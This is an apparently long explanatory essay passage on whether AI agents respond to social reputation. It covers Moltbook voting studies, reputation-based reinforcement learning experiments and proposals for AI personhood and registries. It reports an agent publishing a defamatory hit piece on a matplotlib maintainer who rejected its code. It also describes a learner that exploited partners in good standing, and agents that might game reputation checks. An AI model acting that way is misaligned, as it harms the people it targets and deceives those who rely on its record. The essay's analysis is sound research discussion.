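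The shuffled comparison guards well against mistaking ordinary drift for learning, but the test could easily miss a small effect. In Zerhoudi's larger dataset, 53.9 per cent of posts had no upvotes. When most of an agent's ten posts have the same score, the "best" and "worst" three are chosen almost arbitrarily. The test also needs at least 20 posts from an agent, while the average author in the data had written about seven. It therefore covers only the most prolific accounts, which may also be the most automated.

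The data ended on 8 February, less than two weeks after the site opened. A new forum for people might not have stable leaders by then either. Li and colleagues also didn't run their tests on human users, so we don't know how much people's next ten posts would have changed.

### More posts after a success

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion from 148,335 agents and about a million posts. For each agent, they calculated the share of posts that came after its most upvoted one. This share was about 60 per cent among agents with the most karma and about 35 per cent among those in the middle of the karma ranking. They conclude that agents, like people, post more after a reward.

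Some of that difference could arise by chance. If an agent has written *n* posts and any of them is equally likely to be its best, the share of its posts that come after the best one averages (*n* − 1)/(2*n*). That is 33 per cent for an agent with three posts and 45 per cent for one with ten. If agents with little karma have also written fewer posts, their average share will be lower even if no agent notices its votes.

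Declining activity on the site might push the average above 50 per cent, which chance alone can't do. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that average comments per post fell from 31.7 in the first 11 days to 1.7 in mid-February. If votes became scarcer too, an agent's best post would tend to be an early one, with most of its other posts still to come. Shuffling the scores, as Li and colleagues did, would remove the first problem but not this one.

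Feng and colleagues also compared posts with the personality that each agent's profile declared. After an agent's most upvoted post, average similarity to the profile fell from 0.345 to 0.256, with a drop for 71 per cent of the 9,214 agents. The researchers attribute this to the reward. But agents also drifted away from their profiles over their first week in another of the team's analyses, which didn't depend on votes. To show that votes add to the drift, the researchers would have to compare agents that had a highly upvoted post with similar agents that didn't.

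### Complaining about spam

A token-trading scheme called mbc-20 was an accidental test of whether agents enforce norms. Agents created tokens by posting short strings of code, and these posts made up 57.2 per cent of all posts in MoltNet. Agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone.

Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in communities unrelated to cryptocurrency. Of these, 305 were complaints, such as "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". Agents complained even in some communities that the spam hadn't reached. Chen and colleagues found that agents had also invented an insult, "LinkedIn Molty", for authors of bland, generic posts.

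These complaints are the closest thing on Moltbook to three-year-olds telling a puppet that it is playing wrongly. But there was only about one complaint for every 2,000 spam posts, and nothing suggests the spammers took any notice. The platform deleted much of the spam.

Zerhoudi and colleagues say they found no evidence of agents enforcing norms. They looked mainly at votes, and although some agents objected to bad behaviour in words, they hardly ever used votes to punish it. Of 6.7 million comments, 1,084 received a downvote and 97.3 per cent received no upvotes. The ten accounts with the most material that a program labelled toxic, manipulative or malicious received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes.

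Karma was an equally poor guide to conduct. The agent with the most, about 235,000 points, had written four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues think that such accounts received their karma from outside instead of earning it. Across all agents, karma had almost no correlation with followers (0.001). Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.43 in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* and took it as a sign of trust, but their sample had only 3,050 posts. A few accounts with enormous karma and few followers can reduce the correlation to almost zero, so a sample that missed them could show a much higher one.

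### How far the studies disagree

The three main studies cover different periods and measure different things.

| Study | Data end | Posts | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 8 February | 290,251 | Whether content moves towards well-scored posts | No movement beyond chance |
| Feng and colleagues | 28 February | 1,044,201 | Number of posts, and similarity to the profile, after the best-scored post | More posts among high-karma agents, less similarity |
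| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 1,312,238 | Votes, replies and responses to new instructions | Few votes or exchanges |

An agent can post more after a success without changing what it writes about, so Feng's first result doesn't contradict Li's. The second result needn't contradict it either, because an agent that moves away from its profile may be moving towards its popular posts or towards something that nobody voted for.

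The period also matters, because Li's data stop the day before the flood of token posts and exclude any post repeated more than 1,000 times. A token post is a string of code, which has little in common with a profile that says "I help my human with research". If Feng's comparison includes token posts, agents that joined the scheme after their best ordinary post would seem both to post more and to lose their personality, regardless of how votes affected them. Repeating the analysis without those posts would be an easy way to check this.

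The word "norm" also covers different things. Using a language model as a judge, Feng and colleagues found at least one group of posts with a clear shared pattern in 130 of 189 communities. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5 per cent of communities covered nearly every topic, and that the chess community discussed everything except chess. Posts can share a format without staying on topic. The judge also counted the token posts as a clear pattern, so the test detects repetition whether or not anyone would object to a post that broke the pattern.

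On the evidence so far, Li's negative result on content is more convincing than Feng's positive result on posting, because only Li and colleagues checked what would happen if the votes were meaningless.

### Who was really posting?

All these results depend on the assumption that an agent's posts reveal something about the agent. But an owner can tell an agent exactly what to write, and for a while a security failure let anyone post under any agent's name.

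Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate human involvement from the timing of posts. An agent that follows its timer should post at fairly even intervals, while a person who steps in makes them uneven. Ning Li measured this unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the intervals by their average. Gaps of 4, 5, 3 and 4 hours give 0.18, and four quick posts followed by a fifth more than 15 hours later give about 1.7. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Ning Li treats the 15.3 per cent that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8 per cent that scored above 1 as human-influenced. None of the six viral stories he traced, including the religion, clearly began with an autonomous agent.

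The percentages are less reliable than they seem. Moltbook was offline for about 44 hours during the study, and unless the calculation excludes that gap, it could make an automated agent look human-influenced. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours, and one of its ten intervals includes the shutdown. Its average interval would be 8 hours with a standard deviation of 12, so it would score 1.5 and count as human-influenced although no human intervened. The switch from checking every few hours to every 30 minutes would also make an agent that followed its instructions look irregular.

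Zerhoudi and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from irregular timing. Of the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their study, 99 were irregular, but they acted in bursts far too fast for a person to type, so they were probably running scripts. The busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. Ning Li found similar activity in four accounts that produced 32 per cent of all the comments in his data.

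The number of people involved is uncertain. Ning Li reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind 1.5 million registered agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X (formerly Twitter) accounts linked to agents, nearly all with a single agent each. They looked only at profiles with a linked account, so they would have missed agents registered in bulk and never used. One person can also open many X accounts, and 71 per cent of the linked accounts had neither a picture nor a biography.

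Human direction can make an agent seem to respond to rewards, because an owner who sees a post do well may tell the agent to write more. Scripts can have the opposite effect. A script that posts the same advertisement every minute, whatever votes it gets, would look like an agent that can't learn. *When Agents Talk* describes people who got round the site's checks to run spam campaigns of this kind. So the null result for Moltbook as a whole doesn't rule out learning by a minority of agents left to themselves.

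### Votes that reach neither weights nor memory

Agents on Moltbook had lasting names and histories, which in principle met the first condition for social consequences. In practice, many didn't stay long enough to build a reputation. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7 per cent had become inactive before the last two days of Zerhoudi's data.

The site also recorded what agents did, though other agents paid little attention. About 65 per cent of the comments that Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed had no argumentative connection to what they replied to. Reputation made some difference to how agents were treated, since posts by agents with very high karma nearly always got comments. But agents with negative karma also got comments more often than average, so disapproval could lead to more comments.

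The last link, a change in the agent's own behaviour, is missing. A vote on Moltbook changes a number in the site's database, but the model writes its next post using its weights and the text it has been given. If votes change neither, they don't affect how likely the model is to write any particular post, however many there are.

A developer could use votes to adjust a model's weights, as preference training does with raters' choices. An agent could also save a note that its debugging post got 40 votes and its poem got none, then read the note before writing again. OpenClaw provides a file for such notes, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the agents as having no persistent memory across sessions. Both may be true, because the file provides no memory unless the agent saves something relevant in it. Until about 1 March, the checklist had no step for checking replies to the agent's own posts.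 The public data can't show which agents kept track of their scores.

This might explain why agents complained about spam but seemed to ignore votes. Spam filled the feed they read at every visit, so it was part of the text they were responding to, while an agent's own score could easily never appear in that text.

Zerhoudi and colleagues argue that agents follow the checklist and ignore general advice. Their evidence is mixed. When Moltbook limited new agents' activity, their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4, but a limit enforced by the site would work even if no agent read about it. The new checklist in March made replying to responses the first priority and told agents to upvote what they enjoyed. Over the next four days, post authors took part in their own threads no more than before, and the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4 to 4.8 per cent.

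Votes could still change the population even if no agent learns from them. If owners switch off unpopular agents and keep popular ones running, the average post will become more popular, much as defectors in the donation game die out without learning anything. Nobody has yet tested whether agents with low scores disappeared sooner.

A controlled experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers could set up identical agents, randomly upvote some of their posts, and let only half of the agents save their scores and read them before posting. If only the agents with saved scores wrote more of what had earned votes, missing memory would be a good explanation for what Li and colleagues found. If neither group changed, the agents would also need some reason to care about their scores.

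## Training systems through reputation, and proposals to make them sanctionable

Votes on Moltbook were never used to update the agents' weights. In *reinforcement learning*, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its weights to make well-rewarded actions more likely. Preference training is usually a form of reinforcement learning. A developer can also put several learning programs in the same world, so that each one's reward depends partly on how the others treat it.

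### Other learners as a source of data

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that AI will need such populations because a model can learn only so much from a fixed body of text, and must then produce new data itself to learn more. For example, a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped to start quantum physics, could not have predicted the result.

A program learning alone in a small, unchanging world soon finds something that works and repeats it, so it sees nothing new. A language model trained carelessly on its own output gradually stops producing rarer kinds of text. Other learners help because they keep changing the problem. A chess beginner who plays only grandmasters loses every game, so she never finds out which of her moves were better. Against another beginner she wins sometimes, and the games get harder as both improve.

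Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want *compounding innovation*, in which each discovery creates the opportunity for the next. They concede that every social mechanism they discuss has stalled when used alone. In contests where one side's gain is the other's loss, skilled players end up with a few strategies that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. Imitation spreads discoveries, but when discovery is difficult, individuals do better by leaving it to others, and soon there is little new to copy. Human societies also have institutions, which use reputation, punishment, stories and money to direct selfish people towards what the group needs. The authors propose combining all these mechanisms, which is a reasonable but untested idea.

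Most of this argument supports social embedding rather than answerability, and some of it requires only an opponent. A program can also generate new data to learn from without other agents, by attempting mathematical problems and having a computer check its answers. The argument is more convincing for bargaining, trust and tact, where the difficulty comes from other people.

### A river that somebody has to clean

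McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, built reputation into the reward. In their video game, Clean Up, five players share an orchard and a river. Each apple picked earns a point. Pollution builds up in the river and slows the growth of apples, which stops if the river gets too dirty. Anyone can clean the river, but players can't pick apples while cleaning, so everyone would rather leave it to the others. A player can also spend four points to fine someone 40.

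Each program's reward was what it earned in the game plus a second term:

−*α* × max(*m* − *c*, 0) − *β* × max(*c* − *m*, 0)

Here *c* is how much the program has cleaned recently and *m* is the group's average. The researchers set *α* at about 2.7 and *β* at about 0.18, so a program that cleans four units less than average loses about 10.8 points, and one that cleans four units more loses about 0.7. The researchers interpret the large penalty as a dislike of having a worse reputation than one's peers, and the small one as a dislike of being exploited.

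The researchers trained 120 programs to play under each of two conditions, in groups of five drawn at random. In the *identifiable* condition, every player had its own colour and could see how much each of the others had cleaned. In the *anonymous* condition, the other players looked the same, and the researchers scrambled the information about cleaning. They also recruited 120 people, who played seven rounds under each condition for half a penny a point. In the anonymous rounds, people could see only their own cleaning record.

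When they were identifiable, both people and programs cleaned more, earned more, took turns at the river more and were less likely to divide it into territories. The paper's test statistics allow a rough calculation of how much of the variation between rounds identifiability accounts for, excluding variation the analysis attributes to other factors.

| Effect of being identifiable | Programs | People |
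|---|---|---|
| More cleaning | 78% | 39% |
| Higher group earnings | 87% | 22% |
| More turn-taking | 71% | 9% |
| Less territorial behaviour | 58% | 31% |

The model gets the directions right but the sizes wrong, especially for turn-taking. Some of this gap is expected, because people differ from one another more than programs trained in the same way do.

The reward formula also takes points from a program that cleans too little, even if the other four treat it no differently. The designers have given it something like shame without the worse treatment that people who feel shame usually expect. The formula penalizes cleaning less than the group average rather than rewarding cleaning itself, so if no program cleans, none loses points. Once a few start to clean by chance, the rest fall below the average and can avoid the penalty by cleaning more.

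Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, give a more cautious account of the same experiment. They claim only that their model reproduces the effect of anonymity and that they know of no other model that does, not that concern for reputation caused the human cooperation. As they acknowledge, the programs were told, in effect, that cleaning counts as good behaviour, whereas children have to find that out.

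Some of the human players' improvement may have come from better coordination, which could happen even if they didn't care what anyone thought of them. Players who all look alike can't easily tell whose turn it is, and players who can't see what others have contributed don't know what a fair share would be. An experiment that kept the colours but hid the cleaning records would help to separate the effects of coordination from those of concern for reputation.

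Hughes and colleagues explain that groups took turns cleaning the river, instead of dividing it up, because turn-taking is easier to discover by accident. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless someone else goes to clean, so players have regular opportunities to learn when to clean. Five players moving at random will rarely stay in five separate patches long enough to learn that territories work.

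### Tracing the benefit of a good name

A program without a built-in penalty may learn nothing from a reputation system. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) found that giving learners access to reputations wasn't enough to make them cooperate, although adding an internal reward could help. This fits Nowak's calculation that cooperation can survive a few defectors but can't easily get started among many.

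Lin and colleagues wanted a learner that would discover the value of a reputation from its ordinary payoffs in the donation game. Suppose Ruth helps Carl, Carl reports it, and Alice later reads the report and helps Ruth. Ruth's reward comes from someone she has never helped, after she has done many other things. Standard methods learn from the rewards that follow the actions they try, so they have difficulty connecting Alice's help with the help Ruth gave Carl. Helping Carl lowers Ruth's own payoff immediately, so these methods tend to learn to give nothing.

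The *reciprocity gradient* calculates the connection instead. A gradient is the rate at which a result changes when you slightly adjust an input. Suppose Ruth gives 0.1 more. Carl's report improves by 0.08, her reputation score rises by 0.04, and each later donor who sees the score gives her 0.02 more. If a gift is worth three times what it costs, each of those donors adds 0.06 to her payoff, so she needs at least two of them to recover the 0.1 she gave. The method multiplies the rates along each such path, including paths through other people's reputations, and adds the results.

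The learner needs to know how the other players respond to reputations, so it builds a small statistical model of each from their public behaviour. It practises against these models, then plays more real games to update them. In the main test, one of the other players never gave anything, and another gave more when both its own reputation and its partner's were good. The learner earned about 99 per cent of what full cooperation would have brought. Lin and colleagues also trained learners with standard methods, and these ended up giving almost nothing, whatever the recipient's reputation.

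This training has all four links of a social consequence: others can identify the learner, they report what it did, they treat it accordingly, and its weights change as a result. The change lasts, unlike the effect of a complaint to a chatbot.

However, the same pairs could meet repeatedly in that test, so some of the success came from direct reciprocity. When each pair met only once, the learner's earnings fell to 79 per cent of the reference. It still chose whom to help, but it sent the same report about everybody. This is a serious limitation because reputation matters most among people who won't meet again. The result is good evidence that a newcomer can learn to get along in an established group, but because the other players followed fixed rules, it doesn't explain how the group came to cooperate.

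### Meeting someone new

Reputation training is useful only if the behaviour carries over to new partners. McKee's programs couldn't rely on the habits of four particular partners, because the groups kept changing. But all 120 programs had trained together with the same kind of reward, and they didn't play with people. Lin's learner faced the same kinds of player in training and testing. It might do badly in a village where people condemn anyone who refuses to help, even if the refusal was justified.

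Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues describe cooperative methods in general as brittle in new situations, but they also give more hopeful examples. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*, learned to cope with varied strategies by training against several separate pools of opponents. Another program combined reinforcement learning with a language model and reached human level at *Diplomacy*, a board game in which players negotiate alliances and can betray them. This negotiation makes *Diplomacy* closer to ordinary social life than picking apples is, although a player's good reputation is useful only until someone wins.

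Developers could train a general-purpose language model in a similar way, by letting it deal with partners who remember it and rewarding it based on how they later treat it. A rater's instant approval would then count for less than whether a partner came back after following its advice. To find out whether the model had learned anything general, developers would have to test it with new partners, including some with different norms, and check whether it still behaved well when its reputation no longer affected its reward.

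### An attack by an agent with little to lose

Companies and hobbyists have already released agents that can affect other people's reputations. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected code from an account called crabby-rathbun. According to Willison (2026), the account replied with a link to a blog post it had written about Shambaugh's supposed prejudice. In the post, it complained that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors" and accused him of gatekeeping, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article*.

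In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh explains that matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions. He had written up this task to give beginners practice, and had spent longer doing so than the fix would have taken. The maintainers later decided against the change anyway.

Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where someone had linked directly to its blog. This suggests that the post did him some harm. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story and attributed to him several quotations that an AI had made up. It later withdrew the article.

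Much less is certain about who operated the agent, which called itself MJ Rathbun. Someone claiming to be its operator came forward anonymously in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. In messages that Shambaugh published, this person says the agent ran on OpenClaw, the program most Moltbook agents use, and was a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. They say they did not order the attack or read it before it was published. They also say they usually gave the agent instructions like "respond how you want", and told it to be more professional after people complained.

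They also published its personality file, which describes the agent as a programming god. It includes the instruction "Don't stand down", but also an instruction not to be an asshole. The operator doesn't know when some of the combative lines appeared, and the agent could edit the file.

Nobody has independently confirmed this account. Shambaugh notes that the operator could have invented it, including the file, and that the only available activity logs are the public ones on GitHub, where the code was submitted. He puts the chance that the agent acted without instructions at 75 per cent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 per cent, and that a person was posing as an agent at 5 per cent. One of his reasons is that the long posts appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them. That is good evidence that a program wrote the posts, but someone could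 still have asked for them. The AI Incident Database's *SOUL.md* page lists both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified.

Even if the operator's account is true, the operator let a program publish accusations about a named person without reading them, kept it running for six more days, and avoided most of the consequences by staying anonymous. The agent's account is no longer active and the operator deleted its virtual machine, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). But the same person could set up another agent under a new name in an afternoon, while Shambaugh, whom the agent accused, has to keep his own name.

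The agent published an apology and didn't attack anyone else, so the criticism may have had some effect on it. Outsiders can't tell whether it was responding to the comments it read or to its operator. The original post stayed up after the apology.

### Suing the ship

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes making some agents sanctionable in their own right. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies assign for practical reasons, and argues that they can assign each part separately. An agent could own money, sign contracts and lose its licence without having a vote or a claim to be conscious. On this approach, a court can ask whether giving a speaker something to lose would be useful, without settling whether a speaker with nothing to lose can really assert anything.

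Maritime law provides the main example. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Courts therefore let people sue the ship itself, and can have it seized and sold to pay their claims. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If the agent harms someone, a court could seize its funds or shut down its software.

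This requires the agent to have a lasting identity. It might register with an authority that checks who operates it, inspects its code and takes a deposit. The companies that provide the underlying language models could refuse to serve an agent without valid registration, or one that appears on a list of offenders. Leibo and colleagues describe two ways of organising such a registry:

- An *individualist* registry gives each agent a permanent identifier and punishes the agent that caused the harm, for example by cancelling its registration or keeping its deposit.
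- A *relational* registry allows an agent to operate only if others agree to supervise it. If it causes harm, the supervisors and organisation also face consequences, such as extra monitoring.

The relational version resembles an office, where a manager has reason to correct a careless employee before customers complain. It could also make organisations hide mistakes, since everyone associated with a mistake would suffer if it came to light.

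### Why not hold the owner responsible?

Making owners pay for whatever their agents do would be simpler, but Leibo and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. An owner may say that the damage was unforeseeable, though the law can make the owner pay anyway, as it can with a dog's owner. Their more serious objection is that some owners will be dead, unknown or deliberately hidden, which leaves nobody to charge.

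The matplotlib case supports part of the proposal. Shambaugh needed to know who was responsible, and he could have found out from a registry that linked the agent, MJ Rathbun, to a verified operator. Making the agent a legal person wouldn't have helped much, since it apparently had nothing worth seizing. For most agents running today, reliably identifying owners looks more useful than personhood. Personhood might be useful for the rarer agents that control money and have no owner anyone can find.

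Agent personhood could also help companies avoid blame. If the law had recognised Air Canada's chatbot as a person with its own small fund, the airline might not have had to compensate Moffatt.

Leibo and colleagues suggest such a fund, modelled on the Roman *peculium*, money that an owner set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. Suppose a company can earn an extra $10,000 by releasing a careless agent with a 10 per cent chance of doing $500,000 of damage. The expected damage is $50,000, so a company that had to pay for all of it would not release the agent. If its liability is limited to a fund of $20,000, it expects to lose only $2,000 and releases the agent. The fund would have to exceed $100,000 to change that decision. Compulsory insurance, which the paper also mentions, could cover the full damage, provided the law didn't set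 the limit too low.

The paper assumes that the companies behind the underlying models are already properly accountable, and focuses on the agents built on top. Most of its authors work at Google DeepMind, which develops such models, so readers have some reason to examine that assumption closely.

### Copies, new names and good appearances

People find it hard to escape a bad reputation because they can't easily change their faces or replace everyone who knows them, but an agent can be copied in seconds. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent and one of them cheats a customer. An individualist registry might cancel that copy and leave the other 999 running, although they have the same weights and would probably do the same thing. A sanction meant to prevent more cheating would have to apply to the shared weights or instructions, just as a manufacturer recalls every car of a model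 with faulty brakes.

A banned agent might also return under a new name, as the directors of an indebted firm can close it and open another. Leibo and colleagues suggest identifiers that nobody can transfer, probation for new agents whose operators have a bad record, and permanent records of which agent created which. These measures make it harder to start again under a new name, but they would also place some burden on honest newcomers. If credentials for humans are easier to get or harder to revoke, poor people may sell theirs to agents.

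Registration also depends on cooperation from the companies that check it. MJ Rathbun's operator says they switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Providers would need to share their lists of offenders. Even then, someone could run an agent on a freely available model on their own computer, and the people running the registry could do little except persuade others not to deal with the agent.

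A harder problem is that, even if every agent has one name for life, an agent that learns from its reputation learns to be well thought of, which isn't always the same as behaving well. In an additional test, Lin and colleagues had their learner play a prisoner's dilemma with partners who judged one another strictly. It learned to discriminate between partners, but it also exploited some in good standing to get the highest payoff. In the main test, the learner benefited from sending reports because they could raise the standing of a partner who would then give more, but the reward didn't require those reports to be fair.

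McKee's programs couldn't fake their contribution, because the game measured how much pollution they removed. A public registry would have to rely on complaints, ratings and court judgments, which miss harm that the victim never notices. A company that trained an agent to keep its record clean might get one that is careful only with customers who check their bills. Unannounced checks of its advice would make that strategy riskier, as long as the agent couldn't tell an inspector from an ordinary customer.
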